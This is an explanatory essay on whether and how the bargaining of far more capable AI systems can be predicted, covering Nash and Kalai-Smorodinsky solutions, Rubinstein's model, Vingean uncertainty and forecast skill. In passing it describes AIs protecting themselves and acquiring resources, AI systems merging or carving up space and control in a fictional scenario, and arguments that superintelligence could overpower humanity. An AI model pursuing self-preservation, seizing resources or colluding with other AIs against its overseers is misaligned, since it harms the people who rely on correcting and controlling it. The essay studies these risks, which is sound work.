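# Predicting how far more intelligent minds would negotiate

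## What is being predicted, and what makes a prediction useful

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often have to guess how minds far more capable than humans would negotiate with each other and with people. They use the word "bargaining" broadly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an essay from 2026, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in applying it to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. This includes lawsuits, algorithmic trading, diplomacy between national AI projects, and talks over norms for settling space. Nobody has yet observed a negotiator that outclasses humans in every respect, so the guesses rest on theory and on comparisons with humans, animals and existing machines.

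Much of the interest is practical, because people want to know whether two powerful AI systems that wanted the same thing would fight or settle. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that they might fight even if each faithfully served its developers. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments came to the brink of total nuclear war even though they would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. He doubts that superhuman intelligence in both leaders would have guaranteed a peaceful end. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks the same question about AI and humanity. He expects the two sides to be especially likely to misjudge each other or to be unable to rely on each other's promises, which are both standard causes of war.

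The AIs might combine instead. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post, suggests that AIs will coordinate much more easily than humans do, for example by merging into a single agent whose utility function (the numerical scale on which an agent ranks outcomes) combines those of the originals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional month-by-month scenario, describes something close to this, in which a Chinese system and a stolen copy of an American one form a kind of corporate merger, so entangled that neither can betray the other.

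Whether such systems would deal with humans at all depends partly on how they deal with each other, so a prediction about their bargaining can decide whether a line of work is worth doing now. The economist Robin Hanson has compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property, and he hoped that the robots would keep the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. *Strategic implications* argues that AIs that can merge have no need of law among themselves, so working now to preserve human legal institutions for that time would probably be futile.

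### Alice and Bob

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash described a two-person bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. They have a reason to negotiate because both can gain, and something to settle because there is more than one way to do so. A *bargaining problem*, then, is a situation in which the parties can all gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements.

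Suppose Alice and Bob can share 100 units of a resource if they agree on how to divide them. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Alice can use all 100 units, but Bob can use at most 50. Each cares only about how many usable units they get, and both know all of this.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if there is no agreement, here zero for both. The *surplus* is the total gain over the disagreement point from agreeing, here 100 units if none are wasted. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change would help one party without harming another. Giving Alice 30 and Bob 70 is not efficient, because Bob leaves 20 units idle that Alice could use. Giving them 50 each is efficient, but so is giving Alice 80 and Bob 20, or giving Alice everything, so an efficient division need not be fair. In every efficient division, Alice gets between 50 and 100 units and Bob gets the rest.

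Now suppose that each writes down a demand, in whole units, without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise nobody gets anything. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Alice demanding 70 and Bob demanding 30 is one, because if either asked for more, both would get nothing, and if either asked for less, they would get less. But 60 and 40 is also an equilibrium, and if Bob never asks for more than he can use, there are 51 equilibria.

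*Game Theory*, an encyclopedia article, describes the symmetrical version, where two people divide $100 by the same procedure, and counts 101 equilibria. Strictly, there is one more, in which both demand the full $100 and get nothing, because neither can do better by changing only their own demand. So in that game, equilibrium reasoning alone does not pick the split or even rule out failure. In practice, many people would choose fifty-fifty, which Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out. Theorists have also proposed rules that single out one efficient division, though the best-known rules give different divisions for Alice and Bob.

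Two further ideas appear in most explanations of conflict. *Private information* is something one party knows and cannot prove to the other. Suppose Bob has a fallback worth 30 units to him, but Alice thinks he is bluffing about it. She offers him 20, he takes his fallback instead, and they miss a deal that would have been better for both, such as 60 for her and 40 for him.

A *commitment* is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, and it is credible if the other party can verify that it binds. For example, Alice might make herself unable to accept less than 60. If Bob learns this in time, his best reply is to take 40. But if he has already bound himself to accept no less than 50, they both get nothing, even though neither was wrong about the size of the stock or what the other could use. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a similar case, in which one agent locks in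 a demand for 50% and the other for 70%. Each then does what it had planned to do without a deal, which may be to leave the resource alone or start a fight.

Too little commitment can be as bad as too much. In the textbook AI Safety Book, one cause of conflict is that a party cannot credibly commit to a settlement because it would later have selfish reasons to break it.

### Four things one might predict

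A prediction of how a far more capable Alice and Bob would bargain could be about their exact moves, such as who speaks first, what each demands and discloses, and when one of them gives way. It could also be about whether they reach an agreement, or how they divide the surplus. Or it could be about how the result changes when conditions change, for instance whether Bob gets more once he has a fallback, or whether negotiations break down less often once each side can inspect the other's commitments.

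An observer can predict one of these without being able to predict the others. If Alice and Bob both lose everything without a deal, the observer can be fairly confident that they will agree but have no idea whether Bob will leave with 10 units or 50. If Bob instead has a fallback worth 30, the observer can be sure that he will not knowingly settle for less than 30, without knowing whether he will settle at all.

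Several claims in this literature are about what makes an outcome more or less likely. Torges argues that bargaining is more likely to fail between AI systems that different developers built independently. Training penalises a system for failing to reach agreement with its training counterparts, so it usually performs well against similar ones, but systems from separate projects aren't guaranteed to be similar. Torges's claim could be right whether bargaining failures are common or very rare.

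In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, three AI systems settle their differences in December 2027 by dividing up space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the last 25% for the United States and its allies. Those exact shares deserve almost no weight as a forecast, and the scenario's stated purpose is only to explore what might happen. The reasoning behind the split is more interesting, and a reader could accept it without accepting any of the numbers. Deep-2 and Agent-4 are the weaker side and would probably lose a war, but Elara-3 hates the destruction war would bring and would rather take a smaller share than risk losing everything. Its caution therefore gets the weaker side more than strength alone would win.

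### When a prediction is worth having

Even a true prediction is useful only if it improves on what an uninformed person would have said and could change someone's decision.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over many questions, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025, a technical report on an AI forecasting system). A forecaster who says 90% every time and is calibrated, meaning that the events they call 90% likely happen nine times in ten, scores 0.01 on nine questions out of ten and 0.81 on the other, for an average of 0.09.

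That looks much better than 0.25, but it may not reflect any insight into how superintelligent minds negotiate. If nine in ten disputes of the relevant kind end in agreement, a person who knows only this fact and says 90% every time also scores 0.09. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, defines *skill* as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast, such as chance or the long-run average, because some weather is easier to forecast.

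The choice of reference can reverse a verdict. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, put 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket to six language models, which had to answer without looking anything up. On the later half of the questions, the smallest model scored 0.234. That beats a permanent 50%. But a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes" scored 0.216, so the model did worse than somebody who never read the questions. The four Claude models in the test scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is a real but small lead. (The baseline is slightly generous, since Li and colleagues took the frequency from the same questions that they scored.)

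We have no outcomes against which to score predictions about superhuman negotiators, and no base rate to start from. We can check whether the same style of reasoning beats a simple baseline in cases where the outcomes are known. The obvious baseline for predicting whether parties will agree is how often comparable parties agree. The baseline might be an equal split for predicting the division, and a coin toss for predicting the direction of a shift. It is hard to say what the baseline would be for predicting exact moves.

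The other test is how a prediction affects decisions. "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value", wrote Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification; they gain value by influencing their users' decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, start from that line and give a rule. Suppose a person will lose L if a bad event happens, but can pay C beforehand to avoid the loss. They should pay when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%.

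Suppose AI developers could reliably prevent a war between their systems by making the systems' ways of bargaining compatible. In this invented example, doing so would take 1 unit of resources, and the war would destroy 100. The work is then worth doing if the chance of war without it is above 1%. An analyst who puts that chance at 5% and another who puts it at 60% should both recommend the work, despite their large disagreement. A well-supported estimate of 0.5% would change the decision.

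A prediction's accuracy can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. JWGFVR gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is a high-quality forecast with little value. A confident prediction that superhuman negotiators will make fewer arithmetic mistakes than humans is similar. But a model that forecasts isolated thunderstorms in the right region and the wrong spots may be very valuable to the person issuing the public forecast, even though it does badly on most standard measures. A rough prediction about superhuman bargaining could be similarly valuable. For example, Hanson's advice about law depends on whether AIs would use law to keep the peace among themselves, and people could act on the answer without knowing the AIs' exact moves.

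### Three meanings of "more intelligent"

A system is "smarter than us" if it outperforms humans over a wide range of tasks, though it may still make plenty of mistakes. An agent is "ideally rational" if, roughly, its beliefs and preferences are consistent and its choices follow from them. A system could outperform every human alive and still fall short of that standard. "Better at bargaining" is about results, and is ambiguous, since it can mean finding deals that others miss or taking a larger share of the deals one finds. Alice and Bob can both get better at finding deals, but a larger share of a given deal for Alice means a smaller share for Bob.

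Arguments that AIs will not fight often slide between three claims that each need their own defence: AIs will be smarter than us, very smart agents are rational, and rational agents do not throw away a surplus. The last claim is the weakest. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome that all the parties like less than some other outcome, and treats why intelligent, rational actors would end up there as a serious question. *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) sets out to classify all the causes of such failures, including cases where the agents are rational but are not playing an equilibrium.

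The demand game shows how that can happen. Alice expects Bob to ask for 30, so she asks for 70. Bob expects Alice to ask for 50, so he asks for 50. Each has made the best reply to what they expected, but the demands add up to 120, so both get nothing. Extra intelligence would help if it corrected one of those expectations, but what Alice ought to expect depends on what Bob expects of her, and neither has a basis for picking one of the 51 equilibria. For this kind of reason, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops the assumption that agents will coordinate on an equilibrium. It also does not require them to maximise expected utility.

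Torges goes further and claims that the ability to solve such problems is largely independent of bargaining skill, whether that skill counts as intelligence or as rationality. That seems a little strong, because he concedes that many advanced agents might be "reasonable" enough to agree through discussion on a shared rule for dividing things, and an agent that was good at this would be better at bargaining in the ordinary sense. He answers that training isn't guaranteed to produce such agents.

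## General arguments about minds smarter than the reasoner

If nobody can say anything about a mind smarter than their own, nobody can say how such minds would bargain. The best-known source of this worry is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, quotes Vinge's account of the episode. Vinge concluded that writers who imagine greater intelligences reach a point where extrapolation breaks down.

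In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He described that event as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Read literally, this would rule out all existing models, including bargaining theory. In a later email debate about his idea (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson complained that this amounted to saying that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

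In the same debate, Hal Finney responded to the popular comparison between humans facing superhuman minds and insects facing humans. He argued that insects do predict some human behaviour, at the level of detail that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches have lived off humans very successfully. So a huge gap in intelligence doesn't by itself rule out crude but useful predictions. The comparison is a bit too encouraging, though, because insects evolved their instincts over countless generations of contact with large animals, and nobody has had any contact with superhuman negotiators.

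### Moves and results

The most precise argument for unpredictability is about moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it better at chess than themselves.

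One reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could predict every move by working through the program's calculations on paper. That's true in theory, though it would take too long to be practical. The principle is about prediction without that kind of help.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the same argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. The proof works only if "predict" means predicting more or less everything. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster. Yampolskiy accepts this limitation. He claims only that people can't precisely and consistently predict specific actions, and he says this allows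 for statistical predictions that beat chance.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem does not rule out predicting what one particular program will do. He himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted at a coarser level even though there is no shortcut to predicting their detailed behaviour.

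The usual reply to Vinge is that we can be unsure what a smarter agent will do and still be confident of the result it will bring about, which Arbital calls *Vingean uncertainty*. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a chess match between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any given position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend may not know which way the car will turn at the next junction, but can be confident of arriving.

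Yudkowsky says the visitor has to know that the friend wants to get them to the airport, can plan well enough to do so, and knows the city. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a thermostat allows the same kind of prediction. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat adjusts the heating to reach that temperature. This also suggests that the method will fail when two systems push the same outcome toward different targets. If a room has two thermostats, one set to 18°C and the other to 24°C, and each controls its own heater and cooler, we can't predict the temperature from the settings alone.

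### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone can know the result of a game while knowing little about the moves that produce it. Arbital explains this with a thought experiment in which an observer writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. The observer isn't good enough at chess to know which move is best, so the probabilities are vague. With 20 legal moves, the observer could give each one 5% and be perfectly calibrated.

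A second, hypothetical player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random from the observer's list, using the probabilities on it. If the observer gives Deep Blue a 5% chance of playing a certain move, RandomBlue has a 5% chance of playing it. In any given position, the observer therefore expects the same of both players' next move.

But the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer always assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that lose outright, without realising that they do. RandomBlue then has a 5% chance of playing a losing move on each turn, and about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of getting through 40 turns without playing one. Deep Blue's chance is much better, because the 5% came from the observer's ignorance and Deep Blue can see that those moves lose.

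The observer should also react differently to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Deep Blue picks the move that it estimates to have the highest expected value. If it plays a move that the observer gave only a 1% chance, it rated that move above all the ones the observer thought more likely. The most likely explanation is that the move is better than it looked, so the observer should expect Deep Blue to do even better than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably drawn a bad move at random, and the observer should expect to beat it sooner.

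This difference exists only because the observer cannot work out everything that follows from the rules of chess and Deep Blue's program. An observer who could do so would give Deep Blue's next move a probability of 100%, and RandomBlue, drawing from that list, would play exactly like Deep Blue. A real observer's list omits the important fact that Deep Blue selects its moves for their tendency to win.

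### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to forecasting in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's introduction, which has the same title as their *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, distinguishes facts about the future that are hard to predict from those that are easy. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the main examples. We can safely predict that your lottery ticket will lose, though nobody can say which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can track its molecules.

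Adler explains in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that easy calls are predictions about endpoints, the equilibrium that a system settles into whatever path it takes. Hard calls include when superintelligence will arrive, how people will build it, and the steps by which it might defeat us. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the book's online supplement, makes the same point about the chess program Stockfish. Its human opponents can easily predict that it will win, though its moves are hard for them to predict.

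The distinction is useful, but it doesn't identify which calls are easy. Quirk searched the book for the phrase and found it applied both to "Stockfish will beat you in chess" and to the claim that superintelligence will leave no survivors. He accepts that superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to. A Lawfare review (December 2025) leaves open even whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The book itself says that easy calls can fail, and gives the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

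The endpoint is harder to predict in bargaining than for an ice cube in hot water, because bargaining can end in more than one way. It is more like pinball. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that an atom-sized uncertainty in a pinball's position grows to the size of the table's disks after about 12 bounces. The ball's path is therefore unpredictable in principle, even for a superintelligence, although we know it will end up at the bottom. If the table has several pockets at the bottom, we don't know which one the ball will land in. Alice and Bob's demand game has 51 outcomes in which they agree and use everything, and they might also reach none of them.

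### From chess to bargaining

Chess players measure superiority with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula gives that player an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. An 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. If the players have equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5.

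In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum writer offers to bet their life savings that the program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. That match would be very uneven. But if two equal players both improve by 1,000 points, the Elo formula still gives each an expected score of 0.5. A fight or settlement between two advanced AIs may be closer to this case, and knowing that both are brilliant doesn't help predict which would do better.

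The Elo formula also bases its forecasts on a record of past wins and losses, and we have no such record for superhuman negotiators. Even if we did, the differences between chess and bargaining would limit what we could learn from chess.

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and their expected scores always add up to 1, so a strange move by a much stronger player is a bad sign for the opponent. Alice and Bob, however, can share 100 units or end up with nothing, so both can gain from a deal. A strange offer from a much smarter Bob might be a trap, but it might also benefit Alice in a way she would never have thought of.

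We also know what a chess player is trying to do. A document from the Future of Life Institute notes that people used to explain early chess programs' moves in psychological terms, such as a tendency to move the queen a lot. As the programs improved, these explanations stopped working, and human experts could best guess the next move by asking which move was best. We can't predict Alice's demand this way, because her best demand depends on what Bob will ask for.

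Even in chess, "best" can be ambiguous. *shortform 2* quotes a chess engine developer who describes two kinds of optimal player. One never makes a move that worsens the theoretical outcome, such as turning a draw into a loss, and otherwise chooses arbitrarily. The other also considers the opponent's likely behaviour and maximises its expected score. The developer thinks they would probably be thousands of Elo points apart when measured against an opponent like Stockfish. Still, the first player never loses from a drawn position. Bob has no comparably safe option in the demand game, because only a demand of zero is certain to be compatible with Alice's.

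Arbital allows an exception to Vinge's principle for very simple domains. Its article *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly, so a superhuman player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. The demand game is also simple, since each player has 101 possible demands and a child could check the result of any pair. But we can't predict what superhuman players would do in it, because we don't know what each player expects of the other. A smarter observer who knew no more about those expectations couldn't predict their demands either. Our uncertainty is not really Vingean, because it isn't caused by our missing a best move that the players can see.

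Real negotiations also involve Vingean uncertainty. In Arbital's example, a person from the 11th century sees a sketch of an air conditioner and can't tell that it would cool a house, because they don't know the relevant physics. Similarly, a superhuman Bob might find a use for 80 units when we thought he could use only 50, or find a way to prove how good his fallback is. So we could be wrong about the surplus and the disagreement point, as well as how the parties would divide things.

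### Goals that most agents might share

It is difficult to predict results from goals we don't know, but the idea of *instrumental convergence* offers a partial solution. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

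Bostrom had also disputed Vinge's pessimism more directly. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, he said that if several independent agents were competing after the singularity, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Yampolskiy claims that instrumental goals are universal and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, which is stronger than Bostrom's claim. It also appears to conflict with Yampolskiy's proof that such agents are unpredictable, though the two are compatible if the claim is about the agents' aims and the proof is about their exact actions.

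Instrumental convergence supports some predictions about bargaining. It suggests that advanced agents will often want the same resources, such as energy and raw materials, even if their final goals have nothing in common, which gives them something to fight or bargain over. It also suggests that they will care about how they would fare without a deal, since an agent that can survive without one is better protected.

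But the predictions have limits. Bob can use only 50 units, so any more help him only if he can trade them or use them for protection. The drives can also conflict. An agent that wants to preserve its goals might be reluctant to merge with another into a single agent with combined goals, as *Strategic implications* describes, because the new agent would also care about other things. It might still merge if that served its original goals better than competing. The general argument isn't enough to predict whether it would merge.

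The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usefulness of power doesn't justify predictions of catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he examines mathematical results meant to support such predictions and argues that they fall well short. Even if more power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that AI systems will pursue it, let alone so far as to disempower humanity.

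Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* argues that any system that selects actions because they lead to some outcome will, other things being equal, use convergent strategies that its search can find. This is plausible, and it gives us a reason to expect that Alice would like more resources, but much less reason to expect that she would rather seize them than buy them. In a negotiation, other things are usually not equal. If Alice grabs Bob's share, he may retaliate, and third parties may refuse to deal with her.

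### Coherence arguments

Another set of arguments concerns how capable agents pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. Suppose Alice prefers a lake to a forest, a mine to the lake, and the forest to the mine. She starts with the forest and will pay one unit for each swap to something she prefers. After three swaps, she has the forest again and three fewer units. Someone could keep trading with her this way until she had no units left.

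*Coherence arguments* generalise from examples like this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles meet certain conditions, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities. One condition is transitivity, which rules out Alice's circle. Another is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The argument is that agents that violate the conditions will sometimes do worse by their own standards than they could have. Capable agents would notice and correct this, so we should expect them to act like expected utility maximisers.

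Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that any theorem shows this. His main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose Bob has no preference between a mine and a lake, and still has none when someone adds a small bonus to the mine. He isn't indifferent, because then he would prefer the mine with the bonus. Bob could end up worse off if he swapped the mine with the bonus for the lake, and then the lake for the mine without the bonus. He can avoid this, without being an expected utility maximiser, by never choosing something worse than an option he has already turned down.

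In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell reply that an agent like this resembles a committee whose members can each veto a trade. The members could all expect to do better if they agreed in advance to allow some trades they would otherwise veto, which would push the agent towards complete preferences. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the members reach an agreement, so it can't be used on its own to show that capable agents are good at reaching agreements.

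Rohin Shah made a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a robot does nothing but twitch, we can assign a utility of 1 to the exact history in which it twitches like that and 0 to every other. Alice could burn every contract Bob offers her and still be coherent, if she values burning contracts. So we can't predict anything from the claim that superhuman negotiators will maximise expected utility until we add some claim about what their utility depends on.

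Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), accepts that coherence alone allows strange utility functions, but thinks the arguments still matter because agents that care about outcomes to some extent have a reason to remove inconsistencies that keep them from achieving those outcomes. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues instead that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, and that companies are deliberately building systems that do this because it is economically useful.

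*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post prompted by *The Problem*, objects that a program trained to win in a narrow domain need not turn into one that tries to win in the real world. A commenter replies that nobody is claiming this about Stockfish, only that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among legal chess moves. The reply clears up a misunderstanding, but it restates the prediction more than it supports it. MIRI's argument about long-horizon problems is better evidence because it gives a reason to expect such relentless behaviour in systems that people want to build. Researchers can also test how consistent the preferences of existing AI models are.

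### What the predictions depend on

Some predictions about bargaining hold despite nearly all of these objections. For example, Bob won't knowingly accept less than his fallback is worth to him. To predict this, we only need to assume that he ranks the offer against the fallback and acts on that ranking, not that he has a complete utility function.

Nash's bargaining solution and others like it require much more, because they calculate the division from both parties' utilities. If Thornley's Bob cannot rank a mine against a lake, he has no single utility scale to put into the formula. If Alice's utility depends on something unexpected, as in Shah's example, the formula still gives an answer, but it could be very different from the one we would get by assuming she wants more units.

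The prediction that two superhuman agents would never waste a surplus requires further assumptions. Arbital defines an *efficient* agent as one that never makes a mistake that humans could predict. Such an agent could use any tactic a human could think of, and would notice any alternative to "some hoped-for logic of cooperation" that a human could see. This is a good reason not to rely on AIs overlooking a profitable betrayal, and also a reason to expect them to notice any mutually beneficial deal that we can see.

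But negotiators who notice a deal can still fail to reach it. In the demand game, Alice and Bob can see every efficient split and miss them all if they misjudge each other's demands. To predict that mistake, we would need to know which of them would have the wrong expectation, and that depends on how each forms beliefs about the other.

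## What bargaining theory predicts about ideal negotiators

Economists have for decades studied ideally rational negotiators, who always choose the option with the highest expected utility. No real mind is ideally rational, but a very capable one might come close, so it is useful to ask how much we could predict about Alice and Bob if they were.

The theory also shows which failures more intelligence wouldn't eliminate. If two perfect reasoners can still waste a surplus, AIs with fewer flaws than humans can too. But a proof that perfect reasoners always agree wouldn't show that nearly perfect ones do, because a small mistake about the other side can prevent a deal.

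### Two rules for dividing the surplus

Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He did not describe who makes which offer. Instead, he listed conditions, or axioms, that he thought a solution should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives four in modern form:

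- The deal is Pareto-efficient.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility (symmetry).
- Utility scales are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so changing the scale doesn't change the deal (scale invariance).
- If some possible deals disappear but the one that the parties would have chosen is still there, they still choose it (contraction independence).

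Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal that maximises

(uA − dA) × (uB − dB),

where uA and uB are the utilities that Alice and Bob get from the deal, and dA and dB are their utilities at the disagreement point. A *bargaining solution* is any rule like this that picks one agreement from a bargaining problem.

In the example where Alice can use 100 units and Bob at most 50, Nash's rule gives them 50 each. The product of their shares is 2,500, while a split of 60 and 40 gives only 2,400. The result also follows directly from the axioms. If Bob could use all 100 units, the problem would be symmetric, and the only efficient and symmetric split is 50–50. Cutting his capacity to 50 removes only the deals in which he uses more than 50, so the 50–50 split is still possible and they still choose it.

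This is odd, because losing his best possibilities has made no difference to Bob. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms, which also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes this fraction as large as possible. Alice could gain at most 100 units and Bob at most 50, so she gets 66.7 and he gets 33.3, which is two-thirds of the maximum in each case.

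Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with a condition about new opportunities. If more deals become possible and the most Bob could get stays the same, Alice should not end up worse off, and vice versa. Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose Alice has 100 units to share and Bob can use at most 50. Most of what she sends beyond his first 30 units spoils on the way, so she gives up 3.5 units for each extra unit he receives. Nash's rule then gives Alice 70 and Bob 30. If someone fixes the spoilage, every earlier deal is still possible, but Nash's rule cuts Alice's share to 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives them 63.6 and 31.8 with the spoilage, and 66.7 and 33.3 without it, so both gain from the fix.

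Reasonable people can prefer either set of axioms without making a logical mistake, so two perfectly rational agents could favour different rules. Maximising the total number of usable units would not help them choose, because every efficient division uses all 100.

The two solutions also give different results if Bob acquires a fallback worth 30 units. Nash's rule still gives him 50, because that's already all he can use. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule raises his share from 33.3 to 45.6. Alice can now get at most 70, and Bob can gain at most 20 over his fallback, so the rule gives each of them 78% of those amounts. The fallback doesn't hurt Bob under either rule, but how much it helps depends on which rule applies.

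Nash's symmetry axiom expresses his assumption that the parties are equally skilled. Without it, the other three axioms allow a weighted version of his rule, which maximises

(uA − dA)^w × (uB − dB)^(1−w),

where w stands for Alice's bargaining power. If w is 0.8, Alice gets 80 units, and other weights can produce almost any efficient split. This matters for AIs, because systems from different developers might not be equally good at bargaining. The theory does not supply the weight, so anyone who wants to predict the split has to get it from somewhere else.

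Another problem with the inputs is that a negotiator can gain by appearing less averse to risk than it is. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the country wants a high tariff, the EU wants a low one, and they have to agree on a number between 0 and 1. If both are indifferent to risk, both rules set the tariff at 0.5. If the country is more averse to risk, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule lowers it to 0.33 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's to 0.38. If each side reports its own preferences to someone who applies Nash's rule, each does best by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other reports.

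Nash's solution is also poor evidence that rational parties will reach a deal, because he assumed they would. He wrote that the two, "being rational, would simply agree". Later, he tried to derive his solution from a version of the demand game in which demands that add up to too much still have some chance of success. As that chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches his solution. But Hervé Moulin showed in 1984 that a different game leads to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, so we would need to know which game the AIs were playing to predict which solution they would reach.

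### Taking turns

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) specified the game in more detail. Two players, Alice and Bob, have to divide a pie of size 1. Alice proposes a division, and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, he makes a proposal in the next period, and they take turns until someone accepts.

Pie is worth less to both players the longer they wait for it. Alice's discount factor, d1, is what a unit of pie next period is worth to her now, and d2 is Bob's. If d1 is 0.9, waiting one period reduces the value to Alice of whatever she eventually gets by a tenth. Rubinstein also required that neither player be swayed by a threat that the other would not want to carry out when the time came.

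Suppose Alice keeps a share x whenever she proposes, and Bob keeps y whenever he does. Bob can get y by waiting one period, which is worth d2·y to him now, so Alice has to offer him that much and no more. This gives x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium of its kind, and in it Bob accepts the first offer. If both discount factors are 0.9, Alice gets 0.1/0.19, or 0.53. If hers is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.9, she gets 0.1/0.145, or 0.69. If hers is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.95, she gets 0.05/0.145, or 0.34.

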